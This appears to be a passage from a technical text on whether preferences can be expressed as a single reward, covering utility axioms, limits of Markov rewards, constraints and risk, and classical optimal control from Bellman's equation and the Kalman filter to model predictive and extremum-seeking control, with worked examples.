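Write t·h for a transition t followed by a history h. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, together with the other four, is equivalent to

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the transition and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that may differ from one transition to another.

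The first case is γ = 1. Suppose a pleasant evening is worth 10, a dull evening 2 and an hour's wait −1. A fair coin decides which evening the owner gets, and the owner chooses which of the two the wait would come before. With the wait before the pleasant evening, the owner gets 9 or 2, and with the wait before the dull one, 10 or 1. Both average 5.5. Under the axiom the owner must be indifferent, because the chance of waiting is one half either way and the wait doesn't change the value of what follows.

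With γ = 0.9, whatever follows the wait shrinks by a tenth. The averages become 5 and 5.4, so the owner would rather delay the dull evening. Indifference returns if the evening that follows the wait has a probability of 10/19 and the other has 9/19. In general, with two histories A and B, the axiom is that the owner is indifferent between these lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B;
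- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A.

Setting their expected utilities equal and rearranging gives u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, this becomes the formula above.

The discount factor therefore comes from the owner's preferences. A constant γ below 1 gives the ordinary discounted sum, γ = 1 gives the plain sum, and a transition with γ = 0 ends an episode because nothing after it counts. An engineer who sets γ to 0.9 only to make learning easier may be changing the goal, as with Georgiev and colleagues' robot that never left the wall.

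Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already shown how weaker and stronger conditions on preferences change the form of the utility function. Their basic condition is *memorylessness*, which means that a shared past t never changes the ranking of possible futures. The utility of futures after t and their utility without t then represent the same preferences, so they can differ only by a positive multiplier m(t) and an added constant r(t).

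| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of t followed by h | Effect on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| none | a separate number for every history | the past can reverse what the owner wants next |
| memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 | the past never reverses the ranking of futures |
| temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | the past never magnifies differences between futures |
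| additivity | r(t) + u(h) | the past leaves those differences unchanged |
| path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | only the start and the end matter |

In the last row, φ assigns a number to each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and tennis as examples, since only the result counts in them, unlike gymnastics, where the performance itself counts. The running example satisfies additivity but not path-obliviousness, because cancelling an error at once has a higher cost than halving it repeatedly, although both move the state towards zero.

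### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the reward hypothesis by starting with the behaviour a designer wants. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher total reward than every unacceptable one.

One counterexample has two states that the agent visits whatever it does, with two actions in each. For example, a robot paints a left door and then a right door, each red or blue. The state records only which door the robot is facing. The owner doesn't mind which colour the robot uses as long as the doors match.

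Let L(red) and L(blue) be the rewards for painting the left door, and R(red) and R(blue) the rewards for the right one, including any discount. The four policies have these totals:

- red, red: L(red) + R(red)
- blue, blue: L(blue) + R(blue)
- red, blue: L(red) + R(blue)
- blue, red: L(blue) + R(red)

The two matching policies add up to L(red) + L(blue) + R(red) + R(blue), and so do the two mismatched ones. If both matching policies beat both mismatched policies, the matching pair would have a larger sum, which is impossible because the sums are equal. The same argument rules out a reward for painting the doors in different colours, which corresponds to Abel and colleagues' original example. Their simplest illustration is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

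Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. The owner wants a red right door after a red left door and a blue one after a blue one, so the color of the left door reverses the ranking of the choices for the right. They treat another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples differently, because its acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Those policies produce identical histories, so on Bowling and colleagues' definition nobody can prefer one to the other as a means to a goal.

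Adding the colour of the left door to the state solves the problem in the door example. A reward of 1 when the right door matches that colour then gives matching policies a total of 1 and the others 0. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that makes such additions automatically, turning a problem with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards.

Memory increases the number of states the robot must plan for. It now has two versions of the right-door state. If a task depends on the exact colours of 20 earlier doors, the next state has more than a million versions. A well-chosen summary can be much smaller. To make all 21 doors match, for example, the robot needs to remember only the first colour and whether every door so far has had it. But a person or an algorithm has to find the summary, and the robot has to be able to observe what goes into it.

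Abel and colleagues found tasks that no reward function can express in nearly every setting they tested. They defined each task as a set of acceptable policies and drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. The share of sets with a suitable reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm for determining whether a set has a suitable reward function. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for the policies that differ from it by one action, and then looks for rewards that satisfy the resulting inequalities. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

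A Markov reward also cannot make random behaviour the only optimal choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, show that if two policies are optimal, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too, so playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can't be the only optimal policy. Many learning algorithms do add an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), whether this conflicts with the axioms depends on what independence covers. If it covers the agent's own randomisation, a mixture of two equally good actions can't be better than either. If it covers only chance events in the environment, a preference for random action is consistent with the axioms, but this version of independence is weaker.

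### Incomparable outcomes

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to expressions in a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of behaviour it helps to represent, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they represent the same ranking. Objections to using a single function can therefore be about the preferences themselves or about the language used to express them.

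Completeness is the assumption that an agent, given any two options, either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people can always compare values such as happiness and justice, or even a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two breakfasts will take whichever comes with an extra euro, but an extra euro might not settle a choice between two careers that they cannot compare.

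One reply is that an agent has to do something, so its designer must eventually rank the options. That justifies writing down a ranking for the agent but doesn't show that the designer already had one. A guess written as a number looks as precise as a considered judgement. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan say designers can keep using rewards but should know what they give up by accepting the five axioms.

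A designer could also score behaviour with several numbers instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. The door example shows how this can work without memory. One score gives +1 for a red left door and −1 for a red right door, and a second score reverses the signs. Both totals are at least zero only if the doors match. This works only if the policies are deterministic, because a robot that chose each colour by a coin toss would average zero on both scores and still paint mismatched doors half the time.

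### Constraints and weights

Designers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a two-state example in which no fixed weighting of the two quantities is enough to do this. In a workshop version of the example, a robot starts each shift on the left with probability 2/3 and on the right otherwise. If it starts on the right, it earns one point for output and one for safety. If it starts on the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns one point for output and loses one for safety. Only the first step counts, and average safety must be at least zero.

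If the robot always moves, average safety is −1/3, which breaks the limit. If it always stays, average output is only 1/3. The best policy is to move half the time, which brings safety to exactly zero and output to 2/3. No single reward of the form output plus λ times safety picks out this policy alone. Under such a reward, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the robot always moves when λ is below 1 and always stays when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 it is indifferent, so moving half the time is optimal, but so is always moving, which breaks the limit.

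Bowling and colleagues reply that such constraints conflict with independence. In the workshop, moving from the left breaks the limit, so the designer prefers staying. But if each option is mixed equally with a start on the right, moving has an average safety of zero, which meets the limit. It also has an output of 1, compared with 1/2 for staying, so the designer now prefers moving. The safe starts on the right offset the dangerous moves on the left, although the two never happen in the same shift. Most people would find that a strange safety rule, so this example counts against limits on averages at least as much as against single rewards.

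A limit that applies on every occasion, such as the carbon dioxide limit in Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues' controller, is harder to dismiss. If a designer would accept no chance of a violation in return for any improvement in comfort, then continuity fails. With a finite penalty of €1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of a violation has an expected cost of a tenth of a cent, and some gain in comfort will be worth more than that.

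Even without lotteries, no real-valued function can represent a strict priority between continuous quantities. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for rankings in which a second objective matters only when the first is tied. Suppose the designer wants to minimise leaked gas and, for equal leaks, the energy bill. The function would have to give each amount of leaked gas its own range of values to rank plans with different bills, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would then contain a fraction that no other range contains. But there are more possible amounts of leaked gas than fractions, so no such function exists.

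In practice, measurements come in finite steps. If leaks are measured in whole litres and the bill never exceeds €50, a penalty of €51 per litre reproduces the strict priority exactly for plans whose results are certain. The impossibility proof therefore matters less to an engineer than the failure of continuity, which no finite penalty can fix.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, study a wider class of goals that includes constrained problems. These goals are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a fixed reward function cannot express them all. They treat the problem as a game in which one player improves the policy while another adjusts the reward. The agent still receives one number at a time, but the function that produces it changes as the agent learns.

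### Attitudes to risk

The economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that breaks independence. Many people prefer a certain €1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of €5 million, an 89 per cent chance of €1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of €5 million to an 11 per cent chance of €1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of €1 million removed from both options, so by independence the preference should stay the same. Bowling and colleagues answer that their theorem concerns goals that someone could rationally hold, not people's actual choices.

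An agent can dislike risk and still satisfy all four axioms, so Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan go too far when they conclude from Allais's example that independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives. One example is an agent that minimises the expected value of e^(θC), where C is the total cost and θ is a positive number that sets its aversion to risk. With θ = 0.1, a certain cost of 10 scores 2.72 and an even chance of 0 or 18 scores 3.52, so the agent chooses the certain cost even though the gamble's average cost is only 9. With θ = 0.01, it chooses the gamble.

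An agent with this *exponential cost* can rank possible futures without remembering its past costs, because a past cost c multiplies every future's score by the same factor, e^(θc), which leaves their order unchanged. In the notation of the table, with u = 1 − e^(θC), the reward is r(t) = 1 − e^(θc) and the multiplier is m(t) = e^(θc). The multiplier exceeds 1 whenever a step has a positive cost, so Bowling and colleagues' version of the reward hypothesis does not cover these preferences, even though they are memoryless.

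A penalty on variance behaves worse. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance. This requires remembering the first reward, so Bowling and colleagues recommend adding it to the state. A variance penalty can also violate independence. With a penalty of 3, the agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, but it prefers an even chance of 1 or nothing (which scores −0.25) to an even chance of 2 or nothing (which scores −2), so it would give up part of its winnings to make them less variable.

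### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning they look for an option that meets a minimum standard rather than the best one. Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998), in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, applied the idea to controllers. They object to combining the controller's goal and the cost of control in one index, because the best solution may be too hard to compute or may depend on an oversimplified index. Their controller uses two scores, *accuracy* for how well an action serves the goal and *liability* for what it costs, each scaled to sum to 1 over all actions. An action is acceptable if its accuracy is at least b times its liability, where the designer chooses b.

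Suppose the possible corrections in the running example at x = 4 are −1, −2, −3 and −4. Let accuracy be proportional to the size of the correction and liability to its square. The accuracies are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the liabilities about 0.03, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.53. With b = 0.9, the first three corrections are acceptable and −4 is not. The designer can use any of the three, and can choose among them based on considerations that neither score includes.

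The controller still has to apply one correction. One of Goodrich and colleagues' rules is to take the action with the largest value of accuracy minus b times liability, which here is −2. This rule again uses a single index, with b as its weight. A minimum standard for outcomes also fits the four axioms. If outcomes that meet the standard have a utility of 1 and all others have 0, expected utility is the probability of meeting the standard. Satisficing is more persuasive as advice about limited time and information than as an argument against using one function.

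Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to remove the reward function altogether. One of their examples is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. Their agent maximises κ, the probability of reaching the goal without breaking a constraint:

κ(x) = max over a of [g·c + (1 − g)·c·⟨κ(x′)⟩],

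where g is the probability that action a achieves the goal in state x, c is the probability that it breaks no constraint, and the angle brackets denote the expected value over next states x′. This has the same form as Bowling and colleagues' utility, with g·c as the reward and (1 − g)·c as the discount factor. The agent still maximises one number, although that number now has a plain meaning.

Their stronger complaint is that a reward total discards information. Their agent also records the probability of each kind of success or failure and when it would happen, so that it can reuse plans and people can check them. Nobody can work out from a total of 4.3 whether the badger is likely to die of thirst. This is a good reason to store more than the total, but it doesn't show that the agent needs more than one number to choose between plans. Rewards also don't always make goals harder to combine.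 Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned two routes to a large cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may go straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals before planning, it gets a route that collects all three, and adding reward functions is a simple way to combine goals.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that two of the conditions for writing preferences as one function can fail in biology. They grant that having many drives is not itself a problem, because a fixed function can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. But they argue that completeness fails for evolution, which produces grass and grasshoppers without ranking one above the other. They also argue that independence fails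 for an animal that has to gather food while keeping its risk of death below a limit, since its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage.

The argument about completeness draws a conclusion about organisms from a claim about evolution without enough support. There is no ranking of grass against grasshoppers, but a grasshopper may still have a complete ranking of its own possible futures. The argument about independence depends on describing survival as a limit on average risk, like the safety limit in the workshop. If the animal instead maximises its expected number of surviving offspring, food and danger both matter through their effect on that number, and all four axioms hold. Werbos's mouse has this kind of goal, since it crosses a field in the way that maximises its chance of survival.

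## Choosing actions by predicted future cost

An agent can calculate the best policy from a cost function, which ranks results, and a model that predicts the result of each action. In the running example, halving the error at every step has a total cost of about 26.7 from x = 4. The calculation finds a policy with a slightly lower total cost and shows that no other policy has a lower one.

### Bellman's equation

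The obvious method is to list every plan, add up the stage costs of each and pick the one with the lowest total. The heating agent had four plans for two hours, but it has nearly 17 million for a full day. Bellman (1954) objected in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that this method requires too much information. An agent needs only a rule for what to do in its current state, not its whole sequence of future decisions.

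Richard Bellman had started working on such problems in 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He based his method on the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decision is, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the resulting state. Otherwise the agent could replace the rest of the plan with one that has a lower cost, and the original plan would not have been optimal.

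Let V(x) be the lowest cost-to-go that any policy can achieve from state x. An agent that takes action u pays ℓ(x, u) now and arrives in state x′, from which it can do no better than V(x′). The best first action minimises the sum of the two:

V(x) = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + V(x′)].

This is *Bellman's equation* for an undiscounted total. If chance affects the next state, the expected value of V(x′) replaces V(x′). The optimal policy takes the minimising action in each state.

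If there is a last step, the agent can work backwards from it. With discomfort at €2 per degree, the heating agent begins with the second hour. At 22 °C it should leave the heater off, which costs nothing. At 20 °C it should heat, which costs €1.00. In the first hour, heating therefore costs €0.40 now and nothing in the second hour, while waiting costs nothing now and €1.00 in the second hour, so the agent heats. Over a full day only 300 combinations of hour and temperature can occur, and the agent has to compare just two actions in each.

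The principle relies on memorylessness, meaning that past costs must not change the ranking of possible futures. Bellman was relaxed about such details. When a colleague complained that the principle was not rigorous, he replied that it was "not even precise", according to his memoirs, excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*.

In one of Bellman's examples, a miner has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. Each use either extracts a fixed share of the gold in the chosen mine or extracts nothing and destroys the machine. Suppose the share is one half. Anaconda holds 100 kg of gold and the machine survives there 90 per cent of the time, while Bonanza holds 300 kg and the machine survives 70 per cent of the time. The immediate expected yield is 45 kg at Anaconda and 105 kg at Bonanza. The optimal rule is to choose the mine with the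 higher ratio of expected yield to the chance of losing the machine. This ratio is 450 for Anaconda and 350 for Bonanza, so the miner should start with Anaconda despite its lower immediate yield.

The equation for this problem came from a study of repeated military strikes. Bellman recalled that its solution was easiest to state as a rule for action, a form of solution he had never seen before. He later realised that engineers call such a rule feedback control.

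### The running example solved

In the running example, the next state is x + u and the stage cost is x² + u². Both costs are squares, so a natural guess is that V(x) = Px² for some number P. Bellman's equation becomes

Px² = min over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so

u = −Px/(1 + P).

Putting this action back into the equation and dividing by x² gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to

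P² = P + 1.

The solutions are 1.618 and −0.618. The cost can't be negative, so P = 1.618 (the golden ratio), and the optimal policy is u = −0.618x.

Adding up the costs confirms this. From x = 1 the agent applies −0.618 and incurs a cost of 1 + 0.382 = 1.382. The next state is 0.382, so each stage cost is 0.382² ≈ 0.146 times the one before. The costs are 1.382, 0.202, 0.029, 0.004 and so on, which sum to 1.618. From x = 4 the total is 16 times as large, or 25.9, slightly less than the total cost of halving the error at each stage.

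If the stage cost is x² + ru², the same steps give P² = P + r and u = −x/P.

| Weight on effort, r | P | Share of the error corrected each step | Error left after three steps | Total cost from x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 92% | 0.1% | 17.5 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 62% | 6% | 25.9 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% | 13% | 32.0 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 27% | 39% | 59.2 |

Halving the error is optimal when effort counts twice as much as error. An observer who knew the form of the cost function could also infer the weight on effort from the agent's behaviour by reading the table from right to left.

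Guessing the form of V rarely works for other costs, but an agent can approach V by applying Bellman's equation repeatedly. With one step left, the best action in this example is to do nothing, at a cost of x². Substituting that cost into the equation gives 1.5x² with two steps left, and further repetitions give 1.6x², 1.615x² and so on towards 1.618x².

The agent can also start from a policy and improve it. Cancelling the error at once has a cost-to-go of 2x². If the agent assumes that it will do this from the next step onward, its best action now is −0.667x. Correcting two thirds of the error at every step has a cost-to-go of 1.625x², and another round of improvement brings the cost to within a hundred-thousandth of the optimum. Ronald Howard developed this method, *policy iteration*, in the late 1950s to decide which customers should receive Sears catalogues. Åström and Kumar quote his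 recollection that the predicted gain was a few per cent of the operation's profit, or several million dollars a year.

### Continuous time and the maximum principle

As the time between decisions shrinks toward zero, Bellman's equation becomes a partial differential equation, the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*. Under the best action, the cost-to-go falls exactly as fast as the agent incurs cost, while under any other action it falls more slowly than the agent incurs cost.

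The continuous version of the running example has dx/dt = u and a cost rate of x² + u². Its solution is V(x) = x² with the policy u = −x. Under this policy, cost accumulates at a rate of 2x², and V falls at the same rate. If the agent used u = −2x instead, V would fall at a rate of 4x², but cost would accumulate at a rate of 5x².

The engineer Rudolf Kalman showed in a 1960 lecture, *The Theory of Optimal Control and the Calculus of Variations*, that this equation can be used to prove a policy optimal within a region. It is enough to find a smooth function that satisfies the equation throughout the region and has the right values at the end. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, call Bellman's continuous theory essentially a rediscovery of work by the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory.

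In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin came to the subject through a problem that two Soviet Air Force engineers brought to his seminar, which was how to fly an aircraft along the fastest path. The problem had five differential equations and three controls. *How to mathematically optimize drug regimens using optimal control* recounts that he found the central idea during three nights of insomnia.

Pontryagin's *maximum principle* follows a single path and does not require V for every state. It attaches to the state a second variable p, the *costate*. Where V is smooth, p is the slope of V, or how much the remaining cost would rise if the state were slightly larger. At every moment the optimal action minimises

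ℓ(x, u) + p × (rate of change of x).

The state and the costate obey a pair of linked differential equations, with conditions at the start and end of the path. Pontryagin defined the Hamiltonian with the opposite sign, so he maximised it instead of minimising it.

Calculating one path with Pontryagin's principle takes far less work than calculating V everywhere, but the resulting schedule doesn't respond to disturbances. In the continuous example with a start at x = 1, the principle gives the schedule u = −e^(−t), which produces the same actions as the policy u = −x as long as nothing disturbs the system. If a gust doubles the error halfway through, the policy doubles the correction, but the schedule doesn't change. Pontryagin's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a path that satisfies them may not be optimal.

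One of Kalman's examples is a weight on a spring that a limited force must bring to rest as quickly as possible. The cost is 1 per unit of time, and the expression to minimise is linear in the force, so the best force is always at full strength in one direction or the other. The maximum principle shows this, and also shows that the force must reverse at least once every half swing. It doesn't give a rule for every state, so Kalman found one by building up the cost-to-go, V, region by region. The boundary between pushing and pulling is a chain of semicircles on a graph of position against velocity. V is not smooth at this boundary, so the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation fails there, although Pontryagin's conditions still hold.

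Optimal paths can be surprising. The engineer Arthur Bryson calculated the fastest way to fly an aircraft from sea level to 20 km. Åström and Kumar report that the traditional analysis had predicted the aircraft could not reach that height. Bryson's path was expected to take 332 seconds, and a test flight took 330.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Kalman's best-known contribution to control is the general solution of problems like the running example. The state x and the action u are now lists of numbers, and the next state is Fx + Gu. The matrix F describes how the system changes without control, and G describes the effect of the actions. The stage cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R contain the weights. The optimal cost-to-go is xᵀPx, and the matrix P satisfies the discrete *Riccati equation*:

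P = Q + FᵀPF − FᵀPG(R + GᵀPG)⁻¹GᵀPF.

The optimal policy, the *linear-quadratic regulator*, is

u = −(R + GᵀPG)⁻¹GᵀPF x.

If all four matrices equal 1, the Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1. For a finite number of steps, the designer works backwards from the cost of the final state, applying the right-hand side of the full Riccati equation once per step. The designer does all this before the system runs, so the controller only has to multiply the state by fixed numbers.

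With an infinite horizon, the total cost may not be finite unless some sequence of actions can bring the system from any given state to zero, a property that Kalman named *controllability*. The controller may also leave the system unstable unless every movement of the state eventually affects the part of the cost that depends on the state, which is a form of *observability*. Kalman regarded his answers to these two problems as the main contribution of his 1960 paper.

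Suppose a system in state x under control u moves to 2x + u, and the stage cost is u², with no penalty on x. Setting u = 0 gives zero cost, so it is optimal, and the state doubles at every step. If the stage cost also included x² with any positive weight, the optimal controller would stabilise the system.

Kalman traced the problem to work by Wiener and Hall in about 1943, but their methods did not easily give efficient algorithms for systems with several inputs and outputs. Bellman had also noticed the role of the Riccati equation. In the memoirs that Dreyfus excerpts, he says he published little about it because he was saving it for a student's doctoral thesis, which the student never wrote. Engineers on the Apollo lunar programme soon used Kalman's theory, according to Bernhard and Deschamps.

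### Noise and hidden states

If draughts add a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1 to each step of the running example, the expected cost-to-go after an action is P[(x + u)² + 1]. The extra P is the same whatever the agent does, so the best action is still −0.618x. The total cost now grows forever, but the average cost per step is 1.618. An agent that followed a schedule of actions fixed in advance would let the disturbances accumulate, and its average cost would rise without limit.

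A real agent usually has to estimate its state from imperfect measurements. Let y be a thermometer reading whose error also has variance 1, and let x̂ be the agent's estimate. The *Kalman filter* predicts the next state and corrects the prediction by a share K of the difference between the reading and the estimate:

next x̂ = x̂ + u + K(y − x̂).

The value of K that minimises the expected squared error comes from another Riccati equation. In this example K is 0.618, the same number as in the control policy. Kalman called this correspondence between estimation and control "duality", and Bernhard and Deschamps describe it as still difficult to explain fully.

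The best controller for the noisy system applies u = −0.618x̂. A designer can work on the filter and the control policy independently, a property called the *separation* of estimation from control. For example, doubling the weight on effort lowers the control coefficient to 0.5 without changing the filter, and doubling the variance of the thermometer's errors lowers K to 0.5 without changing the control policy.

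*Certainty equivalence* is a stronger property. It means that the agent should act exactly as it would if its estimate were certain to be right. The economists Herbert Simon, in 1956, and Henri Theil, in 1957, proved early versions for special cases in which the decision maker observes the state exactly. Joseph and Tou extended the result to hidden states in 1961. The standard theorem makes these assumptions:

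- The next state and the measurements depend linearly on the state and the action, with known coefficients.
- The agent minimises the expected value of a quadratic cost, with no limits on the size of its actions.
- The disturbances and measurement errors are additive and Gaussian, have known variances, and are independent from one step to the next.
- The agent can use all its past measurements, or an estimate that summarises them.

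The Gaussian assumption ensures that the Kalman filter gives the best possible estimate. If the agent observes the state exactly, as in Simon's case, the disturbances need only average zero and not depend on the past or the actions.

The quadratic cost matters more. Suppose the room is equally likely to be 2 degrees too cold or 2 degrees too warm, so the estimated error is zero. Each degree of cold costs 9 because the pipes may freeze, each degree of warmth costs 1, and heating itself adds no cost. An agent that acted only on the estimated error would do nothing, at an expected cost of 10. Heating by 2 degrees reduces the expected cost to 2. Separation can still hold in such cases, and Wonham proved in 1968 that it holds for a wider class of costs. The agent then still uses the filter, but its best action may also depend on how uncertain the estimate is.

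Certainty equivalence also fails if the agent doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the state. Suppose the next state is x + bu, where x is the current state, u is the action, and b has mean 1 and variance 1. The agent minimises the expected value of u² + (x + bu)². If b were certainly 1, the best action would be −x/2. With b uncertain, a larger action also makes the next state more variable, so the best action shrinks to −x/3. Åström and Kumar cite Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 example of a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, in which the controller cannot recall what it observed at the previous stage and no linear policy is optimal.

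### The curse of dimensionality

Bellman's equation applies to far more than linear systems, but solving it generally means storing V for every state in a table. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, calculate that if each of N state variables has 100 possible values, the table has 100^N entries. Computers of the day could handle one variable easily and two feasibly, but the million entries for three exceeded their fast memory. Better hardware helps little, since each further variable multiplies the number of entries by 100. Bellman named this problem the *curse of dimensionality*.

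The linear-quadratic regulator avoids the curse of dimensionality because a matrix P describes V completely. Bernhard and Deschamps mention a model of the Italian economy with 20 state variables, for which P contains 210 different numbers. A table of V with 100 values for each variable would need 10⁴⁰ entries.

For other problems, Bellman and Dreyfus proposed approximating V by a polynomial and storing only its coefficients. A polynomial of degree 10 in five state variables has 3,003 coefficients, compared with ten billion table entries. In a test on a problem with one variable, the results differed from the usual table's by less than 0.02. This is encouraging, but a table is already practical for one variable. Researchers later replaced the polynomials with neural networks trained on the agent's own experience.

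Many engineers avoided the full equation. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, recommends a compromise for noisy nonlinear systems. The designer calculates an ideal path while ignoring all uncertainty, builds a filter to estimate the state, and then uses a linear-quadratic regulator to correct deviations from the path. Athans calls the result suboptimal, but it could run on a modest computer and suited aerospace engineers, who needed to keep calculations during operation to a minimum.

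### Receding-horizon control

Faster computers allowed a controller to plan while it runs. *Receding-horizon control*, or model predictive control, repeats the same steps for as long as the system operates:

1. Measure or estimate the current state.
2. Find the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost from that state.
3. Apply the first action and discard the rest.
4. Move forward one step and start again.

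The controller never calculates V for states the system doesn't visit, so it avoids the table that grows exponentially. But as Grüne explains in *Dynamic Programming, Optimal Control and Model Predictive Control*, it gives up exact optimality because it ignores or only approximates the costs beyond its horizon. Each plan is an open-loop schedule, but the controller makes a new one from each new state, so the result is a feedback policy.

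In the running example, a controller with a horizon of one step never acts, because any action adds to the cost now and brings its benefit only at the next step. A horizon of two steps gives u = −x/2, which halves the error at each step, with a total cost of 26.7 from x = 4. A horizon of three gives u = −0.6x and a total cost of 25.90, compared with an optimum of 25.89. Longer horizons change almost nothing here, although a slower system might need many more steps. The predicted cost of a short plan can also be a poor guide to the cost of running the controller.

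A designer can compensate for a short horizon by adding a *terminal cost*, which depends on the state at the end of each plan. Grüne gives the standard condition, which is that from any state where a plan may end, some action must reduce the terminal cost by at least that action's stage cost. If the stage cost also penalises distance from the target, this condition ensures that the system converges to the target. In the running example, a terminal cost of 2x² meets the condition, because cancelling the error has a stage cost of 2x² and reduces the terminal cost from 2x² to zero. A controller with a one-step horizon then applies −0.667x, for a total cost of 26.0.

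Predictive control came from industry, as Åström and Kumar note, and theorists were proving its stability in the 1980s and 1990s. It is appealing partly because it handles limits directly. The linear-quadratic regulator assumes that a motor can supply any force, while a predictive controller searches only among plans within the motor's limits. A train controller, for example, can begin to brake well before a station because its model predicts that braking later would not stop the train in time. Modern software can sometimes solve such a planning problem within a few milliseconds.

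## Adapting the controller with the same cost function

The best policy for the running example, u = −0.618x, assumes that an action of −1 lowers the state by 1. Suppose a worn motor has only half that effect. Starting from x = 1, the old policy has a total cost of 2.64, compared with 2.56 for a policy designed for the weak motor, so adapting would gain little. But with the motor wired backwards, the old policy multiplies the state by 1.618 at every step, and its cost grows without limit.

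The encyclopaedia article *Adaptive Control Theory* distinguishes two ways for a controller to adapt. The controller can identify what has changed in the system and select a policy to match, which is quick but fails if the identification is wrong. Or it can measure how well the policies it has tried perform and use the results to choose the next one, which may take longer but tests whether the new policy works. The article compares a simple servo with a person tracking a moving target. If the sign of the input flips, the servo amplifies its own errors and oscillates, while the person reverses their corrections in less than half a second.

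### Extremum seeking

A controller can look for a better setting without a model of the system. In *extremum seeking*, it adds a small, regular oscillation to the setting and compares it with the resulting changes in cost. If the cost rises when the setting rises, the setting is too high, and if the cost falls, the setting is too low.

Suppose the cost is (θ − 3)², where θ is the setting, and the controller can measure the cost but doesn't know the formula. It starts at θ = 5 and adds 0.1 sin ωt, so the cost is

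(2 + 0.1 sin ωt)² = 4 + 0.4 sin ωt + 0.01 sin² ωt.

The controller multiplies this cost by sin ωt and averages over a full cycle. The first and last terms average to zero, and the middle one gives 0.2, which is the slope of the cost at θ = 5 times half the amplitude of the oscillation. The controller lowers θ in proportion to this average until the average reaches zero, at θ = 3. The oscillation continues there and adds an average of 0.005 to the cost.

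*Extremum Seeking Control* (Oliveira, 2026) traces the method to the French engineer Maurice Leblanc, who proposed it for electric railways in 1922. Draper and Li introduced it to American control engineers in the early 1950s, and their controller for aircraft engines passed its flight tests, according to Åström and Kumar. In 2000, Krstic and Wang gave the first general proof that the method works, for the case in which the setting changes much more slowly than the system responds. They showed that the controller then follows the slope of the cost on average and converges to a region around the best setting. The designer can make this region as small as desired through the choice of oscillation.

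Oliveira quotes a 1958 objection that the method would be too slow to be practical for systems with many settings and time lags, and answers that industry still uses it because it needs so little prior knowledge. Both points can be true, since a controller with 50 settings has to separate the effects of 50 oscillations, but many industrial problems have only one or two settings that matter.

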